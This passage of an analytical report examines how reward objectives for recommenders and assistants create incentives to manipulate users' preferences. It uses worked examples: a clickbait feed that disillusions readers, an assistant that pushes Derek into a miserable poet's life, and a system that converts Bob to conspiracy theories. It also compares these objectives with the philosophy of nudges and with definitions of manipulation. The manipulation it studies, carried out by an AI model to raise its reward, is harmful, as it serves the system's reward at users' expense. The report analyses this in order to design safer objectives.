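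Both comparisons rest on the same assumptions as the recommender case. One of these assumptions is that the system can tell which cognitive state the person is in. This is unrealistic for RLHF, because the text of a conversation reveals little about the annotator reading it.

For the token version, Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming instead that every annotator starts each reply in the same cognitive state, perhaps because they all follow the same guidelines. The chatbot can then learn which replies win approval on average without knowing what the annotator is thinking. The researchers concede that treating every token as a chance to change someone's preferences is a stretch.

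When the assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues compare the resulting mix of people and moods to privileged reward with an arbitrary judge, who might not match any state a real person could be in. They think the neat comparisons above probably make current methods look better than they are.

When annotators judge conversations they took no part in, training rewards the chatbot for influencing the annotators. Users are affected only if the same methods work on them, as flattery probably does. But a chatbot has little opportunity in a single reply to do what Derek's assistant does, which takes several steps and requires the person to change their mind before giving a verdict. A system trained on one rating for each long conversation would have much more opportunity.

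### The same dispute about nudges

A *nudge* steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. A cafeteria might put salads at the front, for example. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in 2008, wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". But in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein recognises that this doesn't specify whether to use people's judgements from before or after the nudge.

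A person's judgments before and after being influenced often agree. A smoker who wishes he could quit, and does so after seeing graphic warnings on the packet, is glad of the warnings both before and after quitting. Such cases may be common, since about 70% of the roughly 200 people in Sunstein's online survey said they had a problem with self-control.

Mary is a harder case. She prefers whichever health plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is a cheap one or an expensive one with better cover, and thinks afterwards that she is better off. Sunstein concedes that her own judgement can't settle which default to use, and that someone has to look directly at her welfare. He still thinks the test is useful because it rules out nudges that people end up disliking.

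Carroll and colleagues report that in 2019 the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein favoured the later judgement. On their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged later judge that it made them better off. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein accept that the test may not give a unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with either option.

Paul and Sunstein's test is slightly safer than final reward. In the test, one person compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, whereas final reward involves comparing scores from different judges. For example, the disillusioned user rates news 11 and clickbait 10. Showing them clickbait once wins on final reward, by 43 to 20. But that user would have given four steps of news 44, so the clickbait fails the test.

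Bob's conversion easily passes this test, however. After four steps of conspiracy theories, Bob the believer rates them 400 and inaction −400. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects to the test because the nudge may itself have produced the approval. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021) illustrates this with a government that nudges a happily childless person into adopting a child. As a parent, the person values the child enormously and is glad of the nudge. They might be just as glad if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail.

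*Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) raises a similar worry about much smaller nudges. Some researchers recommend smaller plates in cafeterias because they think large ones lead people to take too much by mistake, and they report that customers are just as satisfied. But people also use plate size to judge how much it is normal to eat, so a smaller plate could be introducing a bias instead of removing one, and we can't tell which from the customers' satisfaction. Fabian and Dold would rather base nudges on preferences that people have formed by trying things, noticing how they feel, and adjusting. This would help with Derek if his misery as a poet counted as part of what he had learned, but an assistant that controls what he tries also controls much of what he learns.

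Pettigrew himself proposes that people should agree, both before and after a nudge, that it is beneficial. This rules out Bob's conversion, because usual Bob prefers inaction. It also rules out the adoption.

Open for Debate describes a case that also meets this condition. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that someone rates being a parent 9 and being childless 8, and would keep those ratings if they stayed childless. If they became a parent, their ratings would fall to 2 and 1. They prefer parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, so nudging them towards it meets the condition, but it takes them from a life they rate 8 to one they rate 2.

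How bad this is depends on whether an 8 from one self means more than a 2 from another. Maximizing real-time reward relies on the assumption that it does, which is why the system acted even when both of a person's selves preferred inaction. Someone who thinks the system should have followed the two selves in that case can't easily object to this one, where both selves want the nudge.

The writer's curse exposes another weakness in the condition. Derek is ambitious before the assistant's first push and again after it stops. At both times he rates the three steps as a poet +30 and inaction 0, so the plan passes. The condition doesn't count his preferences in between, when he is unhappy and objects to the plan.

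Pettigrew might be able to avoid this result. According to Carroll and colleagues, his condition applies to *global* utilities, which give some weight to what the person values at other times, not to *local* ones, which reflect only what the person values at the moment. If ambitious Derek gave unhappy Derek's ratings more than half the weight, he would reject the plan. But ambitious Derek's +10 arguably reflects that unhappiness already. Letting unhappy Derek veto the plan would block it more reliably, and ParetoUD does this by consulting every self the person could become.

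## Limiting the system's influence on preferences

Every objective so far uses some version of the person to judge the outcome, and each version leads to a bad result for Bob, Derek or the news reader. A designer could instead limit how far the system may change the person. If the feed shows news four times, the user stays normal, and the ratings total 20 whether the user gives them at the start, at the end or along the way. Only a disillusioned user would rate the feed differently, and this user never becomes disillusioned.

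With this approach, the designer also doesn't have to specify which influence is good and which is bad, a task Carroll and colleagues consider very hard. They propose two such objectives. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, while ParetoUD rules out any policy that at least one of the person's possible selves would rate as worse than inaction.

### Leaving the person's course unchanged

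Constrained real-time reward maximises the ordinary real-time sum, but the person may change only in the ways they would have changed under inaction, and with the same probabilities. Charlie, for example, would question his unhealthy thoughts by step 3 without any help. Natural reward lets the therapy chatbot agree with him for two steps even if this stops him from questioning them. The constraint forbids that, because preventing a change counts as influence. It also forbids the chatbot from getting him to question them earlier, at step 2, however much that would help him.

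In the writer's curse, a push at any of the first three steps would make Derek unhappy at a step where inaction would have kept him ambitious. The constraint therefore rules out these pushes, and Derek stays out of poetry for all four steps.

In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues list constant news as the best policy, but their definition doesn't quite support this, because the sequence of cognitive states leaves out the state that the last action produces. A feed that shows news three times and then clickbait therefore satisfies the constraint and scores 23, while constant news scores 20. With a horizon of one step, the sequence contains only the starting state, so the constraint has no effect and the feed shows clickbait immediately.

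This is easy to fix by also including $\theta_H$, the state after the last action, in the sequence. Clickbait then fails the constraint at every step, and only news is left.

The constraint sometimes allows more than inaction. Suppose the feed can also show in-depth reports, which a normal user rates 7 and a disillusioned user 2, and which don't affect the user's trust. The best policy is then to show in-depth reports throughout, for a total of 28. But in most of the paper's examples, the constraint allows only inaction. In real life it would be even harder to satisfy, since the probabilities have to match exactly and almost anything a person reads changes them slightly.

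### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD drops the ban on influence and instead has every reachable self compare a policy with inaction. Carroll and colleagues describe this test as a generalisation of Pettigrew's condition on nudges. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another self worse off.

In the clickbait problem, each self's total depends only on how many of the four items are clickbait.

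| Clickbait items out of four | Normal user's total | Disillusioned user's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 23 | 3 |
| 2 | 26 | 2 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |

With news as the baseline, a policy must total at least 20 for the normal user and at least 4 for the disillusioned user. Only constant news meets both thresholds. Showing clickbait just at the last step also fails, because the disillusioned user rates all four steps and their total falls to 3. ParetoUD therefore needs no modification here.

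Each step Derek spends as a poet takes 10 from unhappy Derek's total and adds 10 to his other self's, so unhappy Derek vetoes every policy that makes him a poet within the four steps. Pushing him at the last step ties with leaving him alone, because the push comes too late to change any of the four steps. The assistant will leave him alone at that step only if the designer adds a rule that breaks ties in favour of inaction.

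ParetoUD also avoids a problem that real-time reward has with scale. If the disillusioned user rated news 11 and clickbait 10, constant news would total 44 for that self, and each clickbait item would still lower that total by one point. ParetoUD would give the same result as before because it never compares one self's points with another's. If a single policy is best for every self, as inaction was for the person whose two selves agreed, ParetoUD always selects that policy or one that every self rates equally highly.

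### A case where ParetoUD allows influence

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, the rule does more than restrain the system. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. In a single step, an assistant can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or it can leave Taylor undecided. The numbers below are illustrative but keep the paper's order of preference.

| | Become a cook | Become a teacher | Stay stuck |
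|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor's rating | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Taylor the cook's rating | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Taylor the teacher's rating | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The cook and the teacher disagree about which career is better, so no policy is best for all three selves, and both careers pass the test. Inaction fails because all three selves agree that being stuck is worst. Constrained real-time reward would leave Taylor stuck once it covers the state after the last action.

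ParetoUD doesn't decide between cook and teacher. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules or other methods from social choice theory could share the gains fairly among the selves. Some of these methods would require comparing the selves' ratings, which ParetoUD avoids.

### What the veto costs

Agreement like Taylor's is rare in the paper's examples. Diana, the tired woman on the sofa, has the same ratings as Bob. While tired, she rates a nudge to exercise −100, so ParetoUD makes her AI trainer do nothing, even though energised Diana would be delighted with the nudge. A therapy chatbot would have to leave Charlie alone if, while endorsing his unhealthy thoughts, he rated a course of having them challenged below no therapy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They say that when no action passes,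 designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

ParetoUD gives a veto to every self the system could produce, including selves it never will. In-depth reports pass in the clickbait problem because, compared with ordinary news, they raise the normal user's total from 20 to 28 and the disillusioned user's from 4 to 8. Suppose engineers add conspiracy videos to the catalogue, and these would turn the user into a believer who rates ordinary news 1 and in-depth reports 0. A feed of in-depth reports now fails, because it would lower the believer's total from 4 to 0. Adding a harmful option can therefore rule out a helpful feed, even if the system never uses that option.

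The designer also has to find out what these hypothetical selves think. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning a self's ratings from people who are already in the same cognitive state. To predict how Derek would feel as an unhappy poet, engineers would ask unhappy poets. The method works only if people in the same state rate things alike, which is more plausible for clickbait than for poetry.

ParetoUD can still let a person end up worse off. Suppose there are no conspiracy videos, and the feed shows clickbait once and then three in-depth reports. The normal user's total is 8 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 29 and the disillusioned user's is 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so both prefer this to ordinary news. Four in-depth reports would give them 28 and 8. Neither policy is better for both selves, so both count as efficient. But the real user is normal only for the first step and disillusioned after that, so their actual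 ratings add up to 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14, compared with 20 for ordinary news.

Under ParetoUD, each self, rating the whole interaction, prefers it to inaction. In that sense it guarantees no harm to any self by construction, as Carroll and colleagues say, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the person who starts as one self and ends as another.

### When inaction is already harmful

Both rules compare everything with inaction, so how well they work depends on the baseline. Suppose the feed already shows clickbait at every step, and the designer counts continuing this as inaction. Inaction then scores 32 by the normal user's ratings and 0 by the disillusioned user's. Replacing even one item with news lowers the normal user's total to 29, so the normal user vetoes the change, and only showing clickbait at every step passes ParetoUD.

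The rule now preserves the harm it was supposed to prevent. The user's ratings along the way total 8 with endless clickbait and would total 20 with news. The veto comes from a normal user, who exists for only one step in a feed like this.

The same calculation works for any baseline in this problem. More clickbait always raises the normal user's total and lowers the disillusioned user's, so a policy passes only if it shows exactly as much clickbait, on average, as the baseline. Constrained real-time reward, which includes $\theta_H$ in the constraint, does slightly better with a bad baseline, as the table shows.

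| Baseline | Constrained real-time reward | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|
| always news | always news | always news |
| a coin toss at each step | toss the coin until the user loses trust, then show news | any policy with two clickbait items on average |
| always clickbait | clickbait once, then news | always clickbait |

In the last row, the constraint requires the feed to disillusion the user at the first step, because that would have happened anyway. After that, the feed can show news. The total along the way is 11, which is better than 8 but far below 20.

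### Choosing a baseline for a real recommender

Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD should improve on "the status quo of the system not existing". The status quo and the system's absence are the same before launch, but very different for a feed that has run for ten years. The clickbait calculation shows how much damage it can do to use the status quo as the baseline instead of the system's absence.

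Experiments can give some idea of life without a system. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US midterm elections, in which people who gave up Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This is close to the comparison the definitions call for, but not identical, because people who leave Facebook after years of use keep any preferences it has already formed, and their friends still use it.

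A company could instead give a random group of new users a simple feed, such as the newest posts from accounts they follow, and compare how their preferences develop with those of new users who get the personalised feed. That would measure the effect of the personalised ranking, not of the whole platform. The simple feed might still be full of clickbait, because writers adapt to the ranking that most users see.

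*Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor as the standard for educational software. Doing nothing is the wrong comparison in settings like this, where the user should learn and change. We can instead ask whether the software changes a pupil more than a good teacher would, or in a different direction.

None of these baselines is neutral, and choosing one is a value judgement, much like choosing a judge. A baseline does have a practical advantage, because researchers can observe a comparison group but not an ideal version of Derek. But the company shouldn't be free to pick any baseline it likes, because it could then count its present feed as inaction and be allowed to keep it.

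### Keeping preferences stationary

A designer who can't settle on a baseline might use the person's starting preferences and try to keep them from changing. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) set this goal for a recommender in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. They worry that a feed can earn high ratings by making people like whatever it shows, which is very easy in their model.

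In the model, the user's preferences $p_t$ and each item $q$ are arrows of length 1, and the user likes an item more the closer the two arrows point. After each recommendation, the preferences become

$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

rescaled to length 1. The number $p_t^\top q_t$ is the user's rating of the item, and $\eta_t$ sets how impressionable they are. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. A feed can therefore pick almost any item the user mildly likes and repeat it until they love it.

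To discourage this, Dean and Morgenstern reward the system for keeping $p_t$ close to $p_0$. Always recommending the item nearest to the user's original taste doesn't achieve this. Suppose someone's taste lies exactly between cooking and gardening videos, 30 degrees from each, and $\eta_t=1$. One cooking video moves their taste to within about 16 degrees of cooking, a second to 8 and a third to 4. The feed has turned them into a cooking enthusiast while showing them only things they like.

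Choosing between cooking and gardening at random, with equal chances, works much better because the pulls cancel out on average. In general, the designer looks for probabilities $\alpha_i$ that make $p_0$ the leading eigenvector of

$$\Sigma=\sum_i\alpha_i\,q_i q_i^\top$$

which is roughly the direction that the recommended items have most in common. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, with high probability, the total drift then grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations. With a single repeated item, it grows in direct proportion. The proof assumes that people become less impressionable over time, and that the catalogue is varied enough. If every video lies to one side of the user's taste, no mixture will hold it in place.

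This result shows that leaving someone's preferences alone can take careful planning. It also requires knowing their original preferences, which the system learns by recommending items, and those recommendations change the person's preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that the system can in principle recover the original preferences from the ratings if the items it has shown are varied enough, but they leave a practical method for noisy ratings to future work.

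The bigger difficulty is that the model leaves out the changes people make for their own reasons, as Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge. This makes no difference for Derek and the news reader, since neither would change if the system did nothing. But a system rewarded for keeping preferences stationary would try to keep Charlie from ever questioning his unhealthy thoughts. Constrained real-time reward is better in this respect because it tracks the changes that would have happened anyway.

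### Putting a price on influence

Another option is to discourage influence without banning it. Micah Carroll and others proposed penalising a recommender for the preference shifts it causes, and tested the idea on simulated users. For the problems here, a simple version subtracts c points for each step at which the person's cognitive state differs from what it would have been if the system had done nothing.

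For the user who gets hooked on clickbait, constant clickbait earns 2 points less than constant news at the first step and 3 points more at each later step. A penalty of 3 per step cancels the later gains, so the feed shows news however long the horizon is. Unlike a discount factor, this penalty also works for the user who loses trust, because it makes disillusioning them even less rewarding.

Unlike an outright ban, a penalty still lets the system make changes that are worth more than it takes away. But the penalty is hard to set. Bob the believer gains 90 points per step over inaction, so a penalty of 3 would not help usual Bob, while a penalty of 90 would block nearly all influence on the news reader. The right size depends on how high the changed self's ratings are, which reward learning from choices can't determine. ParetoUD avoids this problem by never putting different selves' ratings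 on one scale.

### Governing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* rejects the aim of all these proposals. It argues that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that designers should take responsibility for directing it. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Few people think these institutions should avoid influencing preferences.

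The paper criticises ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. Part of its reasoning is that inaction leaves a person's reward function unchanged by construction, which is wrong because people can change under inaction. Taylor's case also shows that ParetoUD rejects inaction when every self prefers something else. The practical complaint is still fair, since selves rarely agree as neatly as Taylor's do.

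In place of a veto, the paper would have the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within several limits. One of these, *bounded influence*, loosens the constraint that Carroll and colleagues use. It measures how far average preferences under a policy π move from those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$,

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

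where d is some measure of distance. The total over the interaction must stay within a budget B, and no single step may exceed $\delta_{\max}$.

A budget is more realistic than requiring no influence, but an average can hide large changes in individual users. If a normal user counts as 0 and a disillusioned one as 1, a feed that destroys the trust of one user in ten and leaves the rest alone moves the average by only 0.1. If a feed pushes half its users to one political extreme and half to the other, the average may not move at all. The exact constraint would catch both cases because it compares the probabilities of every course a person could take.

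Another limit, *epistemic integrity*, forbids the system from worsening factual errors that shape what people want. This explains what is wrong with a misleading headline more directly than any of the ratings do. It doesn't help Derek, who has no false beliefs for the assistant to exploit. *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person not regret the interaction too much when looking back. The assistant would pass this test with Derek if it let him regain his ambition first, as it does under final reward.

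Protecting Derek would therefore depend largely on the influence budget and the system's estimate of his well-being, and the paper doesn't specify the size of the budget, the distance measure or the baseline. It also concedes that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. In those cases someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, a decision that constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD were meant to avoid. *Constructive Alignment* is right that a tutor or a therapist can't avoid it, but trying to improve people is much harder to justify in a news feed. The paper suggests that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a tool with small, passing effects can follow simpler rules than one people talk to every day.

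## Can the model tell manipulation from welcome influence?

The table shows the best policies for both problems under every objective, with a horizon of four steps. To put the results on one scale, it also shows the sum of the person's ratings if they rate each step as it happens. An asterisk means the system's last action doesn't affect the score.

| Objective | Best policy in clickbait | User's ratings at the time | Best policy in the writer's curse | Derek's ratings at the time |
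|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | news three times, then clickbait | 23 | leave him alone* | 0 |
| Final reward | always news | 20 | influence him three times, then do nothing | −30 |
| Initial reward | always clickbait | 8 | influence him* | −30 |
| Natural reward | always clickbait | 8 | influence him* | −30 |
| Constrained real-time reward (counting the state after the last action) | always news | 20 | leave him alone | 0 |
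| Myopic reward | clickbait once, then news | 11 | any policy | between −30 and 0 |
| Privileged reward, original self as judge | always clickbait | 8 | influence him* | −30 |
| Privileged reward, changed self as judge | always news | 20 | leave him alone* | 0 |
| ParetoUD | always news | 20 | leave him alone* | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues have a similar table that mostly agrees with this one. The clearest disagreement is about initial reward, for which they list constant clickbait whatever state the user starts in and constant influence whatever state Derek starts in. But a user who starts out disillusioned rates news 1 and clickbait 0, so four steps of news score 4 and four steps of clickbait score 0. Their entry also conflicts with their row for privileged reward. For this user, initial reward adds up the same ratings as privileged reward with the disillusioned user as judge, yet they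 list clickbait for the first and news for the second. This is probably a slip. They may have meant that the policy stays the same if the user's state changes later.

A second table in the paper's appendix covers systems that replan at every step, and its entries for initial reward are correct. The paper attributes these entries to replanning, but the starting state is enough to explain them.

Replanning changes the outcome for Derek under final reward. The assistant plans to push him for a few steps and then release him, so that ambitious Derek gives the verdict. But at each step it makes a new plan, which again starts with a push and leaves the release for the last step, so it never releases him. Derek stays an unhappy poet forever and never gives the approval that was supposed to justify the pushing.

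Ties cause a smaller discrepancy. When policies tie, the rule is to list the least desirable one, which is why the myopic assistant always influences Derek. The same rule should make the assistant with real-time reward push him at the last step, but Carroll and colleagues list inaction at every step. The model doesn't determine which is right. Derek would care, though, because a push at the last step leaves him an unhappy poet when the system stops counting reward.

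The paper also marks each policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, but these marks don't come from the model. Real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are marked desirable in both problems.

### Same numbers, different verdicts

Carroll and colleagues think no better objective could also produce the marks using only the states, actions, transitions and ratings. Their argument rests on the example of Diana, the tired woman with an AI personal trainer.

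The trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she will be tired and won't want it. Her ratings and the transitions are identical to those in Bob's conspiracy example, with "nudge" in place of "conspiracy theories" and "energised" in place of "believer".

An objective that uses only this structure must therefore recommend the same thing for Bob and Diana. It can't recommend nudging Diana to be more active without also recommending that Bob be converted to conspiracy theories, so it can't match the view that Diana should be nudged and Bob left alone.

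This report's two main problems can be retold in the same way. Suppose an app can show a child magic tricks, which she rates 5, or explain how tricks work, which she rates 8. After one explanation, she permanently rates tricks 1 and further explanations 0. These are the numbers from the clickbait problem, but the policy that was judged good there would now keep the child from ever learning how a trick works.

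The writer's curse could also describe a smoker who wants to quit and rates each day without cigarettes +10. An assistant can keep him off them by pushing him, but then he is miserable and rates each of those days −10. When the assistant stops pushing, he smokes again and wishes he didn't. Many people would want the assistant to keep pushing, though they object to the same thing in Derek's case.

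A critic can reply that these descriptions leave out what makes the cases different. Smoking damages the man's health, and conspiracy theories are false. If the model included everything that matters, the two problems would no longer have the same structure.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description. They answer that designers will always have to work with one, because they can't expect people's ratings to capture everything morally relevant. A reward-learning method could easily return similar numbers for Bob and Diana. They add that even perfectly accurate ratings could coincide if ratings from different selves have no common scale. In that case the ratings show only how each self ranks the options, and Bob's and Diana's rankings match.

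The critic is right that a fuller description would separate the cases. We could add a variable for whether the system told the truth, then write an objective that penalises lies. But someone would have to decide, from outside the model, that truth matters here and how much.

The paper considers a single problem that starts at random with either Bob or Diana. Its claim that any objective must go wrong in one of the two cases is too strong, because an objective can depend on the outside state. A designer could write one that uses usual Bob's ratings for Bob and energised Diana's for Diana. The claim holds only for general rules that ignore what the states stand for, but those are the rules that matter for an assistant that will meet situations nobody has listed in advance.

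The argument also works only if the two verdicts differ, and not everyone will agree that they do. A strict opponent of paternalism would leave both people alone, as ParetoUD does. Carroll and colleagues mark nudging Diana as hard to assess and leaving her alone as more or less acceptable. They assume only for the sake of argument that nudging her is right.

### Preferences about preferences

The model leaves out what people think of their own preferences. Usual Bob would presumably hate to become a believer, while tired Diana may well wish she were someone who enjoyed exercise. In a DR-MDP, a person in a given cognitive state can rate actions and their effects on the outside world, but can't directly rate a change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that allowing such ratings could help capture which influence is legitimate.

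Pettigrew (2018) considers a similar idea in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. His character Giang values seriousness and not frivolity, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance right, and if Giang spends more time with her, his values will drift towards hers. Pettigrew agrees that Giang's wish about his own values can settle this case.

Appealing to higher-order preferences won't settle every case, because they can change along with the ordinary ones. Bob the believer is probably glad to be a believer. If ambitious Derek is proud of his ambition and unhappy Derek considers it a youthful mistake, they disagree at both levels, and we still have to choose between them.

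### Four marks of manipulation

Perhaps what matters is how the system changes someone. If so, we need to know whether influencing people for reward is manipulation. Manipulation has no agreed definition, even when humans do it to each other. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that existing definitions draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

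**Incentive.** A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward during training. The models represent this well. Under initial reward, for example, the assistant earns 10 for every step Derek spends as a poet, so it has an incentive to make him one.

Clickbait is a stranger case because the model leaves out the part that seems manipulative, the headline that tempts people into opening an article they won't like. The user is never misled in the model, and the only change is disillusionment, which happens when the user sees through the trick. So the event that counts as influence is closer to the end of the manipulation than to the manipulation itself.

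A system can have an incentive to change people without manipulating them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. It earns reward by changing what pupils believe, which it must do to be useful. An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either, since an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

**Intent.** In the paper, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that the system has a mind. The paper also discusses a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to be better. By this definition, even the myopic assistant intends to push Derek when it happens to do so, because the push only has to be as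 good as the alternatives. A definition by Ashton, a co-author of the paper, also requires the system to foresee the result and benefit from it. The myopic assistant does not meet this definition because it gains nothing from the push.

Another test is to change how the world works and see whether the system adapts. Suppose clickbait no longer disillusioned anyone. A feed that maximises initial reward would carry on as before, but one that maximises real-time reward would switch from mostly news to constant clickbait. By this test, the real-time feed is the one that intends to influence the user's state of mind. It is also the one that treats its user better, so intent to influence someone can be benign.

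The test examines only the policy, which is all the model provides, so it can't show whether the system reasoned its way to that policy or learned it by trial and error. To find out for a real system, researchers would have to look at how it works inside, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to do so.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The paper treats it as a likely requirement for manipulation. It calls influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree.

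Neither model represents what the person knows about the system. In clickbait, the user presumably doesn't realise the headline is exaggerated. For Derek, "influence" could mean an honest pep talk or fake praise from invented readers, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. If the assistant is open about what it is doing, the first push could be persuasion, because ambitious Derek would welcome it. The second push looks more like coercion by the authors' definitions, because it comes when he is unhappy and wants to stop, but the model represents both pushes as the same action.

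Engineers could add a variable for what the person knows, but they would struggle to measure it. People can be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may encourage them to say yes.

**Harm.** Under one definition the authors cite, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. We can make this comparison in the models, but the answer depends on who judges. The table shows how much the person gains or loses from four steps of clickbait compared with four steps of news, and from constant pushing compared with none.

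| Judge | Effect of clickbait | Effect of pushing Derek |
|---|---|---|
| original self | +12 | +30 |
| changed self | −4 | −30 |
| the person at each step | −12 | −30 |

The original self sees a benefit in both cases, and the other judges see harm. Harm was supposed to help us decide which influence is acceptable, but we can't measure harm until we decide whose ratings count.

### Making the cognitive state part of the situation

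There are several arguments that the selves never really conflicted. The most technical one treats the cognitive state as part of the ordinary state, so that a single, unchanging reward function can depend on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that defining this function still requires deciding who rates each step.

At every step, the person has one cognitive state before the system acts and another after, and a reward function could use either. This choice is easy to overlook because using the person's state "at that moment" sounds like the only option.

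| Who rates each step | Clickbait | Writer's curse |
|---|---|---|
| the person before the action | news three times, then clickbait | leave Derek alone |
| the person after the action | always news | influence Derek at every other step |

The first row uses real-time reward. The second row moves the rating later by a fraction of a step, which changes the answer. The assistant makes Derek a poet and then immediately releases him. With his ambition restored, he rates the step he just spent as a poet +10. Repeating this earns 20 over four steps, although his real-time ratings for those steps add up to −20.

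The reformulation also makes the problem easy only by leaving out one side of the dispute. If Derek rates only the life he is living, the +10 that ambitious Derek gives a poet's life never appears.

Pettigrew discusses a philosophical version, which he calls the Unchanging Utility Solution. Suppose someone prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to bring them one of the two on Friday. They should choose chocolate. Their values haven't changed, because they want a pleasant taste on both days, though a different food provides it.

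Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream but not for deeper changes. In his example, Aneri may come to value conformity much more if she joins the police. The most obvious thing she might value throughout is getting whatever she prefers at the time, and adding that up over her life comes very close to real-time reward. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. If joining the police would satisfy Aneri's new values slightly better than another job would satisfy her present ones, she would have to join, however much she would change.

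His other objection involves Chinara, who wants to have written a novel. She doesn't much care for the writing itself, and she expects to stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. She never gets something while she wants it, so the theory implies that she shouldn't start. Pettigrew thinks it would be quite rational for her to write it. This should make us a little less confident about the good mark for leaving Derek alone. Derek's case is worse than Chinara's, because he actively dislikes the life, but both show that people can reasonably want things they won't want at the time they have them.

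### One true reward function

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function, or that we could recover it if it existed. Someone who believes in such a function could say that the ratings seem to change only because we measure it badly.

If we could recover the true function, it would probably help with the news reader. Someone who knew what was behind each headline would presumably prefer news, and both versions of the user might accept that verdict. It isn't clear what Derek's true function would be, because he can know everything about poetry and his own future misery and still have to decide whether the poems are worth it. A function that covers both of his selves would already have to contain the answer, so assuming that such a function exists doesn't help us find the answer.

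Pettigrew calls the corresponding idea in philosophy the One True Utility Solution. He grants that it could handle every case, but rejects it because it requires an extreme form of objectivism, which holds that certain values are correct for everyone.

### Disillusionment as a change of belief

A more modest idea works better for clickbait. If disillusionment changes only the user's beliefs, they may have wanted good articles all along. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could model beliefs separately from preferences and score each step as the user would if their beliefs were correct. Otherwise, the system might earn more reward by deceiving people.

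In the clickbait example, each self is wrong about one item. The normal user gives clickbait 8 because they mistakenly expect a good article. The disillusioned user gives news 1 because they now distrust the whole feed, though the news is as good as ever. A user with correct beliefs would rate news 5, as the normal user does, and clickbait 0, as the disillusioned user does. The best policy is then to show news throughout, for a total of 20. This removes the conflict without the designer having to choose between the two selves.

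With these ratings, showing clickbait once and then news scores 0 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, as if the user went back to enjoying the news straight away. But a real user who had lost trust might not open the articles. The model would still have to track the user's beliefs because they affect what the user reads, even if mistaken beliefs no longer affect the ratings.

This also explains part of the difference between Bob and Diana, because Bob's new ratings rest on false beliefs and Diana's need not. But someone has to decide which beliefs are false, and that is easier for a misleading headline than for a political argument. Carroll and colleagues warn that separating beliefs from preferences will always involve such value judgements.

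It doesn't help with Derek, who accepted in advance that he might be unhappy and needn't have learned any new fact about poetry since.

### Weighing Derek's selves

If Derek's selves really disagree, we could look for a compromise. Pettigrew thinks a person who makes a choice acts on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as a government acts for citizens who disagree, and so should decide by global utilities, which his condition on nudges also uses. The global utility of an outcome is a weighted average of the local utilities of every self that exists in that outcome.

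Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for Changing Selves*, applies this to the parent who was happily childless before a nudge. Before adopting, this person rates parenthood 8 and childlessness 12, but as a parent they would rate parenthood 128. If the present self gets three times as much weight as the future one, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is higher than childlessness at 12. Pettigrew also considers the person who prefers parenthood both before and after but would be much worse off as a parent. Beforehand, this person rates parenthood 128 and childlessness 120, but as a parent they would rate parenthood 12. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is lower than childlessness at 120, so this person should stay childless.

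For Derek, compare leaving him alone with pushing him at the first three steps, which makes him a poet for three steps. Ambitious Derek rates that plan +30 and unhappy Derek −30. If unhappy Derek has weight w and ambitious Derek has the rest, the plan scores

$$30(1-w)-30w=30-60w$$

Leaving him alone scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the verdict changes at w = ½. With the three-to-one weights from the parenthood examples, w is ¼ and the plan scores +15, so ambitious Derek should become a poet.

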